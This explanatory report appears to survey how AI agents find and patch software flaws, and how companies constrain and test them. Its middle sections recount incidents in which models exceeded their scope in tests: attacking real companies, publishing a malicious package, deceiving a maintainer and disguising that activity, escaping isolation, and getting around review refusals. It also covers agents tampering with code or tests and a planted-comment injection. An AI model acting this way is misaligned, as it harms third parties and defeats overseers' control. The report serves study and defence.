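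Unintentional mistakes are another reason to separate the patching and probing agents. Cloudflare found that a searching agent would edit the source code so that its exploit worked, then report the flaw it had created. Cloudflare now requires every proof to run as a test against the original, unedited code. It also has a validator that tries to disprove findings but cannot file any of its own. The patching agent can test its work in a copy of the running service, as OpenAI's does. Separation slows the work somewhat, because the second agent has to learn about the flaw from the first agent's report.

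If both agents run on the same model, they are likely to share its blind spots. A misunderstanding that makes the probing agent miss half of a flaw may also make the patching agent leave that half unfixed. Cloudflare uses one model for discovery and another for validation, having learned that different models find different flaws in the same code.

Separate permissions don't stop malicious instructions from passing between the agents. The patching agent reads the probing agent's report, so an instruction planted in the code can reach it through that report. If both agents run on the same model, a trick that worked on one may well work on the other. Using a different model for each reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Separate logins also wouldn't correct a model that tended to withhold flaws or plant new ones. The software that starts both agents and gives them their credentials needs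 strong protection too, because an attacker who controls it can undo the separation.

### The store of unfixed findings

Both agents need a record of what they have found. Cloudflare keeps its findings in a shared system, which in June 2026 held 13,841 from 145 repositories. Removing duplicates and low-risk or misdirected reports left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Every flaw came with a draft patch and a working test that demonstrated the flaw. Cloudflare says the findings came from an isolated research experiment and were not active, unpatched flaws in its live products.

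If a company's findings do apply to its live systems, such a store would be very useful to an intruder, because the searching, checking and ranking would already be done and the tests would show how to trigger each flaw. Recordings of the agents' work can be just as revealing. Okta recorded every session so that its experts could return to any step and question the model further, which helps with review but creates another copy of the same information.

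An attacker who can write to the store could also mark a real flaw as a duplicate or as fixed, and engineers might never look at it. OpenAI requires approval before agents write to its issue tracker, and an independent check of the deployed fix before it treats a flaw as closed. Reading the store is harder to restrict strictly, because agents have to compare new findings with old ones to recognise duplicates. Cloudflare's design partly solves this by having ordinary code select a short list of similar findings, which is all the agent reads. Cloudflare did this because having a model compare every finding with every other becomes unworkable at scale, but it also limits what a hijacked agent would see.

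### Proposing a change or merging it

A patching agent can open a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it is merged into the main code. Cloudflare's agent never merges changes. It runs the test for the flaw before and after its patch, and the system blocks the change if the test still fails. A human must review whatever passes. Cloudflare calls this rule non-negotiable, because a model left to patch freely will fix one flaw while breaking an unrelated feature or adding new flaws.

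*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, supports that caution. Models in the study wrote patches for difficult new flaws after receiving information of mixed accuracy. On average, only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the program.

Requiring human approval means that changes wait for a reviewer. On a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, Cloudflare's system takes about 14 hours to find some 80 distinct flaws and propose fixes. Fixes for the ten or so most serious flaws reach production in five days, and the others take 15 to 20. Part of that delay is deliberate, since releasing 80 patches at once could break the service.

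Accounts of fully automatic patching tend to leave out a human reviewer. Ramp, a finance company, titled its account of its work "100 vulnerabilities patched with 0 humans". OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* reports that, in the same work, agents found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days, and humans reviewed the pull requests. Ramp also requires an engineer's review before merging code from another system, which monitors its production software and proposes repairs.

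OpenAI's Defense Factory also has people review consequential changes at the end of the process. OpenAI increased the agents' capacity for work separately from their permission to make changes. Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of the project's opening sprint. More than 250 people took part, so the speed did not come from agents alone.

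OpenAI later had to roll back 0.53% of its fixes. This figure and 1Password's much worse result measure different things. OpenAI counted fixes that had already gone through its tests and review, and a rollback usually means somebody noticed a problem, so the figure would not include a patch that left part of a flaw in place unnoticed.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has automated nearly all of its dependency patching, which means replacing outside components that have known flaws with fixed versions. The component's developers have usually tested the new version already, so an agent has less to get wrong than when it writes new code. Cursor's staff still triage the flaws that agents find in the company's own code. Deciding what to automate by type of change seems more sensible than applying one rule to every patch, especially where a bad update is easy to reverse.

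### Who can stop it

Users get tired of being asked every time an agent needs to go beyond its limits. According to Claw Times, OpenAI saw its own developers respond by turning off the sandbox, writing rules that were too permissive or approving actions they didn't understand. OpenAI's alternative is auto-review, in which a second agent judges each request. The company reports that this interrupts users about 200 times less often.

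The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials or destroy things. If it fails to answer in time, the software denies the request. If a user insists on an action the reviewer has refused, the reviewer takes that into account but can refuse again if the policy requires it. An organisation can write its own policy, which overrides individual employees' settings.

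Auto-review covers requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it won't catch harm done with permissions the agent already has. The reviewer is a model and may make the same misjudgements as the agent it checks. OpenAI recommends human oversight for riskier work. If routine requests keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises changing the boundary so that safe work fits inside it, instead of instructing the reviewer to approve them.

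People must also be able to stop an agent that is already running. Okta's staff can follow the agents on a live dashboard, and OpenAI paused its system for assigning findings when too many duplicates were getting through. An emergency stop must also cancel the agent's credentials, because actions the agent has already authorised may continue. During the theft, Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. It had to devise new procedures for revoking authorisations, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

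Stopping an agent is easier to justify when little work would be lost. Cloudflare saves findings as they arrive, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Cloudflare designed this for technical failures, but it also lets a worried engineer stop a five-hour scan and keep the findings so far.

### Permissions for an invented company

Suppose a payroll company wants one agent to search its main service for flaws and another to repair them. It could put together the following permissions from published advice and practice.

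| Decision | Probing agent | Patching agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Payroll service and connected programs, without secrets files | Affected code and the finding, without secrets files | Cloudflare, Daniel Vaughan |
| Run code | A new isolated copy for each run | A new isolated copy for each run | OpenAI |
| Internet | Off | Off, with packages installed beforehand | OpenAI, Daniel Vaughan |
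| Credentials | None for production | Low-privilege token and signed changes | OpenAI, Datadog |
| Change code | No changes to the code under test | May open a change, and a human decides on merging | Cloudflare |
| Findings | Submits them to a separate validator | Cannot close them until a separate check of the deployed fix | Cloudflare, OpenAI |
| Leave the sandbox | Only if the reviewer agrees | Only if the reviewer agrees | Daniel Vaughan |

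An outside library might contain a comment telling any AI agent to upload the company's passwords and report the library as safe. If the probing agent tries to follow the first instruction, it will find no passwords to read and no network to send them over, and the reviewer should refuse any request for access to either. Permissions can't stop the agent from following the second instruction, because writing a false conclusion needs no special access. A second search with a different model, or an engineer who knows the library, might find a flaw that the false report hides.

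The company also has to provide people to review the patches. If one scan found as many flaws in its service as in a typical Cloudflare repository, its engineers would have about 80 proposed changes to read. It would do better to scan one part of the service at a time, no faster than its reviewers can read the patches, than to let them approve patches they haven't properly read.

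## Testing whether agents stay within their authorised scope

Permissions do not always keep an agent within its scope. In 2026, several agents got into real companies' systems while being tested. Some used connections their testers had left open, and others broke out of their isolation. An organisation that runs a probing agent therefore needs to know what the agent does when it can leave its scope.

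### Three reasons an agent strays

Sometimes an agent's limits are unclear. A tester may list the machines to attack but not say whether the agent may use the public internet. Sometimes the environment is misconfigured, so an agent that has been told it is in a simulation can reach real systems. Sometimes the agent detects a limit, or clear signs that it has left the exercise, and continues.

The remedy depends on why an agent went outside its scope. Unclear limits call for better instructions, a misconfigured environment needs its network fixed, and a model that ignores limits needs more training or closer supervision. The causes can also combine. A misconfiguration may explain how an agent reached a real company, but not why it kept attacking once it had evidence that the company was real.

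The prompt and the network settings usually show whether anyone stated the limit and whether a connection was open. Establishing what the model understood is harder. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can be incomplete or misleading. Investigators learn more by restarting the model partway through a recorded run with one thing changed. If an explicit ban keeps the model within scope, unclear limits were probably the main cause. If the model attacks just as often after stronger signs that the target is real, better wording may not be enough.

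### The exercise with 19 events

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve protected data. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

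In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and to deceive the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also put exploit code meant for the test network on a server open to the internet, though the setup didn't work.

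Mythos 5 went outside its authorised scope in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are hard to compare because the runs affected one another, with some agents using accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

Agents went out of scope partly because the limits were unclear. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI says mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of scope. AISI says it still can't be certain when the agent understood that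 its actions were real.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the laboratory that later tested GPT-6 Cyber. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts included a list or description of the systems in scope.

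Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It also deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

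The third, an internal research model, compromised another company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely.

Anthropic changed its explanation between the two disclosures. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their targets were real and recklessly pursued their task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

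The new judgment rests partly on restarted runs, in which Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers gave it clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Unclear limits seem to explain much of its behaviour, although it had already recognised the company as real and hardly questioned whether it was allowed to attack.

By contrast, clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently while pursuing the flag.

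The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents and says the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises. That assessment does not cover the AISI exercise, where Mythos 5 tried to disguise what it had done.

### Hugging Face and the other companies

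OpenAI's most serious incident began in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Its models, including Sol and a more capable research prototype, were working on ExploitGym, the exploit test OpenAI also used to compare its specialised and general models. OpenAI (2026) says the models exploited a zero-day in the software that supplied packages to the environment, then reached a machine with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

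OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They had to defeat a barrier to get online, so neither vague wording nor an open connection explains this incident well. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse for the test, so the incident doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

A separate OpenAI incident resembles Anthropic's. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its own models but later withdrew it.

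Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects some observers' suspicion that the companies were advertising how powerful their models had become. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he says the companies need much better security and calls the events "genie" AI rather than "rogue" AI. The label fits most of the published evidence, in which agents pursued their assigned task by means their testers had not intended.

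### What the testers changed

OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow research. It reported the zero-day to the vendor and deactivated and encrypted the prototype. By September it was monitoring all internal work in which Astra models used tools, and required models to pass alignment tests before internal use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

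AISI noticed its incident through unusual network traffic three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began, and then stopped the runs within about an hour. It is building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, since impossible tasks seem to encourage agents to go outside their authorised scope.

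Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must isolate the agent by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation and state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A misconfiguration can make the claim false, and the agent may then doubt everything else it was told about its surroundings. The instruction still applies even if the agent does have internet access.

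Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the earlier incidents. Those that block actions during a run reliably detected the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident, because it treated Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated as true. A monitor needs the actual scope and network records to check such statements.

METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess the Hugging Face case.

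### Tests that tempt a model to stray

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. It gives an agent an extremely difficult exploit task and places easier targets nearby that are outside the assignment. The agent exceeds its scope if it attacks one of them. Anthropic has tested whether its models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026.

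| Test | Model | Strayed |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, for the Astra release | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% of runs |
| Honeypot, for the Astra release | GPT-6 Astra | 0% of runs |
| Honeypot, for the GPT-6 Cyber release | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% of runs |
| Honeypot, for the GPT-6 Cyber release | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% of runs |
| The same, with deployment instructions | GPT-6 Cyber | 0% of runs |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
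| Weakened sandbox | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% of scenarios |

According to Riley's figures, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the out-of-scope systems in 99.93% of runs without deployment instructions, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49%. At those rates, the new model would go out of scope in about 7 of 10,000 such runs, and the old one in about 551.

The 100% result with deployment instructions doesn't by itself show that the instructions help, though they may well do so. A stray rate of 0.07% implies at least 1,300 or so graded runs, because a single stray in a smaller set would produce a higher rate. If OpenAI ran the second set 1,400 times and the instructions had no effect, a model that strays in 0.07% of runs would still have more than a one-in-three chance of never straying in that set.

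The two sets of Honeypot results also shouldn't be read as one ranking. Sol strayed outside its authorised scope ten times as often as GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model of the same generation that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The version of Honeypot used to test Astra included only the hardest problems and ran at the highest reasoning effort without production safeguards, which may explain part of the difference. After OpenAI slightly updated that version, Sol's rate rose to 59.6%, while Astra's stayed at zero.

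Astra's result of zero is some evidence of general restraint, because OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, although it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. Astra solved the assigned problem by legitimate means in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually gave up or ran out of attempts without taking the easier route.

### When the limit is explicit

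AISI gave Astra a difficult simulated security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Stating the limit therefore prevented nearly all of the strays, so unclear instructions were the main cause in this setting, but they don't explain the remaining two runs. Over 10,000 runs, these rates would produce about 1,200 strays without the explicit limit and 40 with it. An organisation that relied on Astra's result of zero strays from the Honeypot would have expected none in either case.

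Astra often tried to ask for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Anyone who relies on these requests as a safeguard should therefore make sure the agent has to wait for the answer.

OpenAI has also tested what Sol and Astra do when they are blocked. In one test, auto-review, the second agent that judges requests to leave the sandbox, had just rejected an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar, and Astra never did. In another test, the model met an obstacle such as an access error or a content policy. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards, but Astra still did not treat every obstacle as a limit.

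Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving AISI's results out of the launch announcement. OpenAI did publish them in the system card. But its *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card, says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope and doesn't mention AISI's finding. A customer who read only the summary would miss the most useful practical result, that the wording of the scope made a thirtyfold difference.

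### From a test rate to a rate at work

Tests such as the Honeypot measure how often a model exceeds its authorised scope in situations chosen to tempt it. The rate in ordinary jobs also depends on how often such situations arise. GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeds its scope in about one in 18 test runs. If one ordinary job in a thousand presented the same temptation and the others presented none, it would do so in about one in 18,000 jobs.

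The real rate could also be higher than a test suggests, because ordinary work offers opportunities to exceed scope that the test leaves out. The Honeypot for Astra planted only two services. An agent that ignores both might still use a password it finds in a configuration file.

OpenAI did not describe the 0.07% of runs in which GPT-6 Cyber went outside its authorised scope. Seven full break-ins in 10,000 runs would be a more serious problem than seven mild probes of a neighbouring service. The failures might also share a cause, such as a particular kind of task, and customers who do that kind of work would then face a higher failure rate than the average. Even a short description of each failure would make the result much more useful to customers.

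Models also often suspect they are being tested, which may make them behave better or worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Each time, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would attack a real target. But Mythos 5 had also said the real internet was simulated, so a model's claim that its environment is simulated is a poor reason to disregard a bad result.

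It is safer to use a test's rates to compare models than to forecast how they will behave in deployment. Mythos 5's rate in the weakened sandbox was 39%, compared with 3.1% and 3.3% for the two newer models, which is strong evidence of improvement on those scenarios. The difference between the newer models is too small to guide a choice between them.

OpenAI came closer to ordinary conditions by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. For each task, it had Sol and Astra produce the final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 73 tasks (0.135%) for Sol and 34 (0.063%) for Astra. These flags cover more than scope violations. In the tasks where neither model voiced a suspicion of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so such suspicion probably doesn't account for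 the whole improvement.

Sol strayed in more than half of the Honeypot runs, but in the replay it drew a serious flag in only about one ordinary task in 740. Astra never strayed in the Honeypot, but it drew a serious flag in about one ordinary task in 1,600. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch. A permission profile could have prevented the first by hiding the token and the second by blocking edits to the deployment script, without relying on the model's judgment.

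## Checking that reported flaws are real and patches work

An agent that stays within its authorised scope can still report flaws that do not exist and write patches that do not work. Its owner has to check the reports before engineers spend time on them, and the patches before users install them.

### Checking a finding

The owner first tries to reproduce the flaw by running the agent's proof of vulnerability on an unmodified copy of the program. A working input from the agent saves a lot of labour. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

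One failed run doesn't prove that a report is wrong. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between autonomous systems that find and fix flaws, one flaw crashed its program only on the second execution. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but systems that ran them only once threw away valid proofs, according to *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The tester also needs the right sanitizer, a set of checks that a compiler adds to a program so that it halts on certain kinds of error. Only one of the seven finalists handled a flaw that the most common sanitizer cannot detect.

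Okta found that models often overrate the flaws they report, so the owner then has to decide whether each flaw matters. Contests and benchmarks mostly skip this step, because an input that crashes the test program scores a point even if no one could send it to a real service.

Most systems identify duplicate reports by comparing crash traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed. A comparison that is too strict reports one flaw many times, while one that is too loose discards real flaws as duplicates. For example, the contest included five overflows in a single function that differed only by line number, and systems with coarse methods treated them as one. Four finalists also used their patches to group reports, since proofs stopped by the same patch probably share a cause.

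### Checking a patch

The checks on a patch run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Broken code | The flaw may be untouched |
| The proof of vulnerability no longer works | A patch that misses the known input | Other inputs may trigger the same flaw |
| Existing tests pass | Damage to behaviour the tests cover | Untested features may have changed |
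| Related inputs fail safely | A check that is too narrow | There may be a route nobody tried |
| The service still does its job | A lost or altered feature | Rare uses may have changed |

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each proof ten times on the patched program because some flaws appear only occasionally. They counted only crashes caused by the flaw, since a program that correctly rejects a bad input often exits with an error, which a careless test would record as a failed patch.

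The last two checks used tests that the project's own developers had written when they fixed the flaw. In the programming language PHP, for example, the `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list, because the code wrongly treated both as text. The developers corrected how the function recognises types. Another possible patch raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the second patch also rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test detects that this feature has been removed.

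A patch can also be too narrow. noze's *Model-generated patches* reports that more than a third of the successful patches in 1Password's study were "fragile", meaning that they added a narrow check instead of fixing the cause. For a flaw in the software library Spring AI, models often just neutralised particular characters in the user's input, which blocks the known attack but may let a variation through.

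Sometimes the right behaviour depends on what the program is for. In an example from Meta (2025), a program copies text into a space with room for eight characters, and longer text overflows it. The patch prevents the overflow by copying at most seven characters and adding an end marker, but the program now shortens long inputs without warning. That may be harmless in a log message, but if the text were a customer's account name, the program might confuse two customers whose names start with the same seven characters.

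*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses five criteria for a correct repair. It must close the flaw, keep legitimate behaviour, block variations of the attack, leave the grading mechanism unchanged, and build and run. The fourth is needed because an agent can pass a test by tampering with it. An organisation can prevent much of this tampering by keeping its acceptance tests where the patching agent cannot write to them.

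### The rules of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the largest contest so far in automatic repair. Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final a year later. Their systems worked without human help for around 143 hours on 53 challenges, which the organisers had built from real open-source projects in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credit.

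The organisers had planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in the projects so that they would know what there was to find. They based most of them on past flaws but wrote them afresh so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and six hours to search a recent change in others.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could earn 1 point for judging whether a supplied security alert was genuine, and up to 7 for linking a proof, patch and alert that concerned the same flaw. A wrong link turned that reward into a penalty. The value of proofs, patches and judgments fell steadily to half by the deadline.

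The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. This discouraged teams from flooding developers with guesses but still let them experiment.

A patch had to stop every proof that any team had submitted for the flaw, as well as the organisers' own. This is a good way to test a patch against related inputs, because a team can't pass by blocking only the input it found.

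### The finalists and their results

| Team | System | Approach | Score | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Many methods at once, with eight patching agents | 392.8 | 83.8% of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Fixed steps, with models only where older tools fall short | 219.4 | 79.2% of 24 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | Agents working from a list of suspected flaws | 210.7 | 31.7% of 63 |
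| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 23 independent strategies using language models | 153.7 | 23.3% of 60 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 53 components covering every task | 135.9 | 100% of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Conventional fuzzing, with models in a supporting role | 105.0 | 75.0% of 4 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with costlier models as a fallback for patching | 9.6 | 33.3% of 3 |

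The accuracy column only approximates what a maintainer would care about. A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to build, failed to stop the flaw, or addressed a flaw that the team's other patches already covered. Patches that stopped the flaw but failed the function tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate. Theori's low figure came mainly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system did too little to remove duplicates.

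The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. At the award ceremony, Andrew Carney, who ran the programme, said that 12 of the real flaws were in Java and six were in C (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). All 11 patches were for Java, and three had no proof of vulnerability, so nobody could check those three against a known bad input.

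Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, and the systems had patched 12 of them. Of the 15 in Java, 14 made the program run out of memory or exceed the limit on nested function calls. Such flaws usually let an attacker stop a service but not take it over. The C flaws included two memory overflows, which can be more serious. The real-world results are encouraging evidence that the systems can find flaws, but weaker evidence that they can repair the most dangerous ones.

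Systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgment on an alert or a link between them, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 synthetic vulnerabilities they patched. That overstates what one organisation would pay, because seven teams were often working on the same flaw and the total also covers everything else they found.

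### Three percentages for the same 43 patches

Published accounts of the contest give different success rates because they divide by different totals. The award slides listed 70 planted flaws, but DARPA later corrected the number to 63.

| Round and number of planted flaws | Found | Patched, as a share of planted | Patched, as a share of found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
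| Final, 70 as first announced | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |
| Final, 63 as corrected | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |

The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones they found. DARPA's article incorrectly gives 68% as the share of vulnerabilities "identified" that were patched.

How much teams appear to have improved since the semifinal also depends on which total is used. The share of planted flaws that teams patched rose from 25% to 68%, while the share of found flaws that they patched rose only from 68% to 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more flaws. This comparison is rough because the organisers changed both the challenges and the rules. In the semifinal, for example, a team could submit patches only for flaws it had itself proved.

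### What decided the contest

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to stability and accuracy. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases, while Trail of Bits' system stopped gaining points after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and would have taken second place without the 16.3 points it lost to the accuracy penalty. 42-b3yond-6ug's low patching score was mostly due to a bug in its submission software.

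Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools under laboratory conditions to see how hard the flaws were to find and patch. Ordinary fuzzing on many processors found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two basic patching agents, given a working proof of each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33 of them, respectively. A system that applied such methods reliably throughout the contest would have ranked among the top three.

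The more elaborate systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or pass a mathematical check, and they patched 16 flaws that defeated both basic agents. But a basic agent could patch nine flaws that none of the finalists repaired. In one case, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark, a very large program, took most of that time. An organisation can miss repairs in the same way if it sets time limits without measuring how long its software takes to build.

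### Patches that passed the tests and failed review

The two basic agents also provide the best evidence of how much automatic tests miss. They were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers independently read every patch that built, stopped the proof and passed the function tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

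Some patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Others were incomplete, such as one that secured a component for reading XML files but left out a critical setting. One image-processing patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Another patch introduced a new mistake that made part of the program unreachable. In Wireshark, patches relied on the length given in the packet instead of the length the program had verified. An agent that doesn't know which value to trust can repeat the original error in its repair.

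Zhang and colleagues say most finalists had lower error rates than these basic agents, but they base this on the contest's accuracy figures, which don't come from the same kind of manual review. They also say the contest did not assess whether patches were semantically correct. Each of the 43 flaws counted as patched therefore had a patch that passed the contest's tests, but a maintainer might have rejected some of those patches.

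The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review its own failures. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues caution that the mix of flaws Shellphish patched may also explain its accuracy.

### Repair tests from 2026

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a function test adds to an exploit test. It collected 100 real flaws from 60 Python projects, each with both tests. The exploit test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, and the project's ordinary tests had to pass on both.

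They then tried six repair methods, which together produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test. Of these, 104 also passed the function tests, and reviewers judged 98 of those equivalent to the developers' own fixes. Someone who relied on the exploit test alone would have accepted 21 patches, or about 18%, that failed the function tests or the review. A few of those may have been good patches that failed a fragile function test. The six that passed both tests but failed review left out conditions that the developers' fixes handled.

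The best agent, OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4, correctly repaired 41 of the 100 flaws. The same model repaired only four when it had to write a patch in one attempt without running anything. Both were told which lines the human fix changed, so the difference came largely from the agent's ability to test and revise its patches. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, so 41% is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

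In Vul4Py, 94% of the patches that passed both tests were correct, compared with 58% for the two basic agents in Zhang and colleagues' study. The models and flaws differed, but the tests probably explain part of the gap. Vul4Py takes its exploit tests from the developers' fixes, so people who already understood the flaw wrote them. An organisation that has just discovered a flaw has only the proof its agent produced, so more bad patches will probably get through until someone writes better tests.

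Le and colleagues reach a less encouraging conclusion from 112 historical bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. Newer models are better at stopping the crash but pass the developers' tests only slightly more often. Telling an agent how to build and test a project raised its success at stopping the known crash by about 20% in C and C++, where build methods vary, and by much less in Go and Rust. A company can write those instructions once and reuse them.

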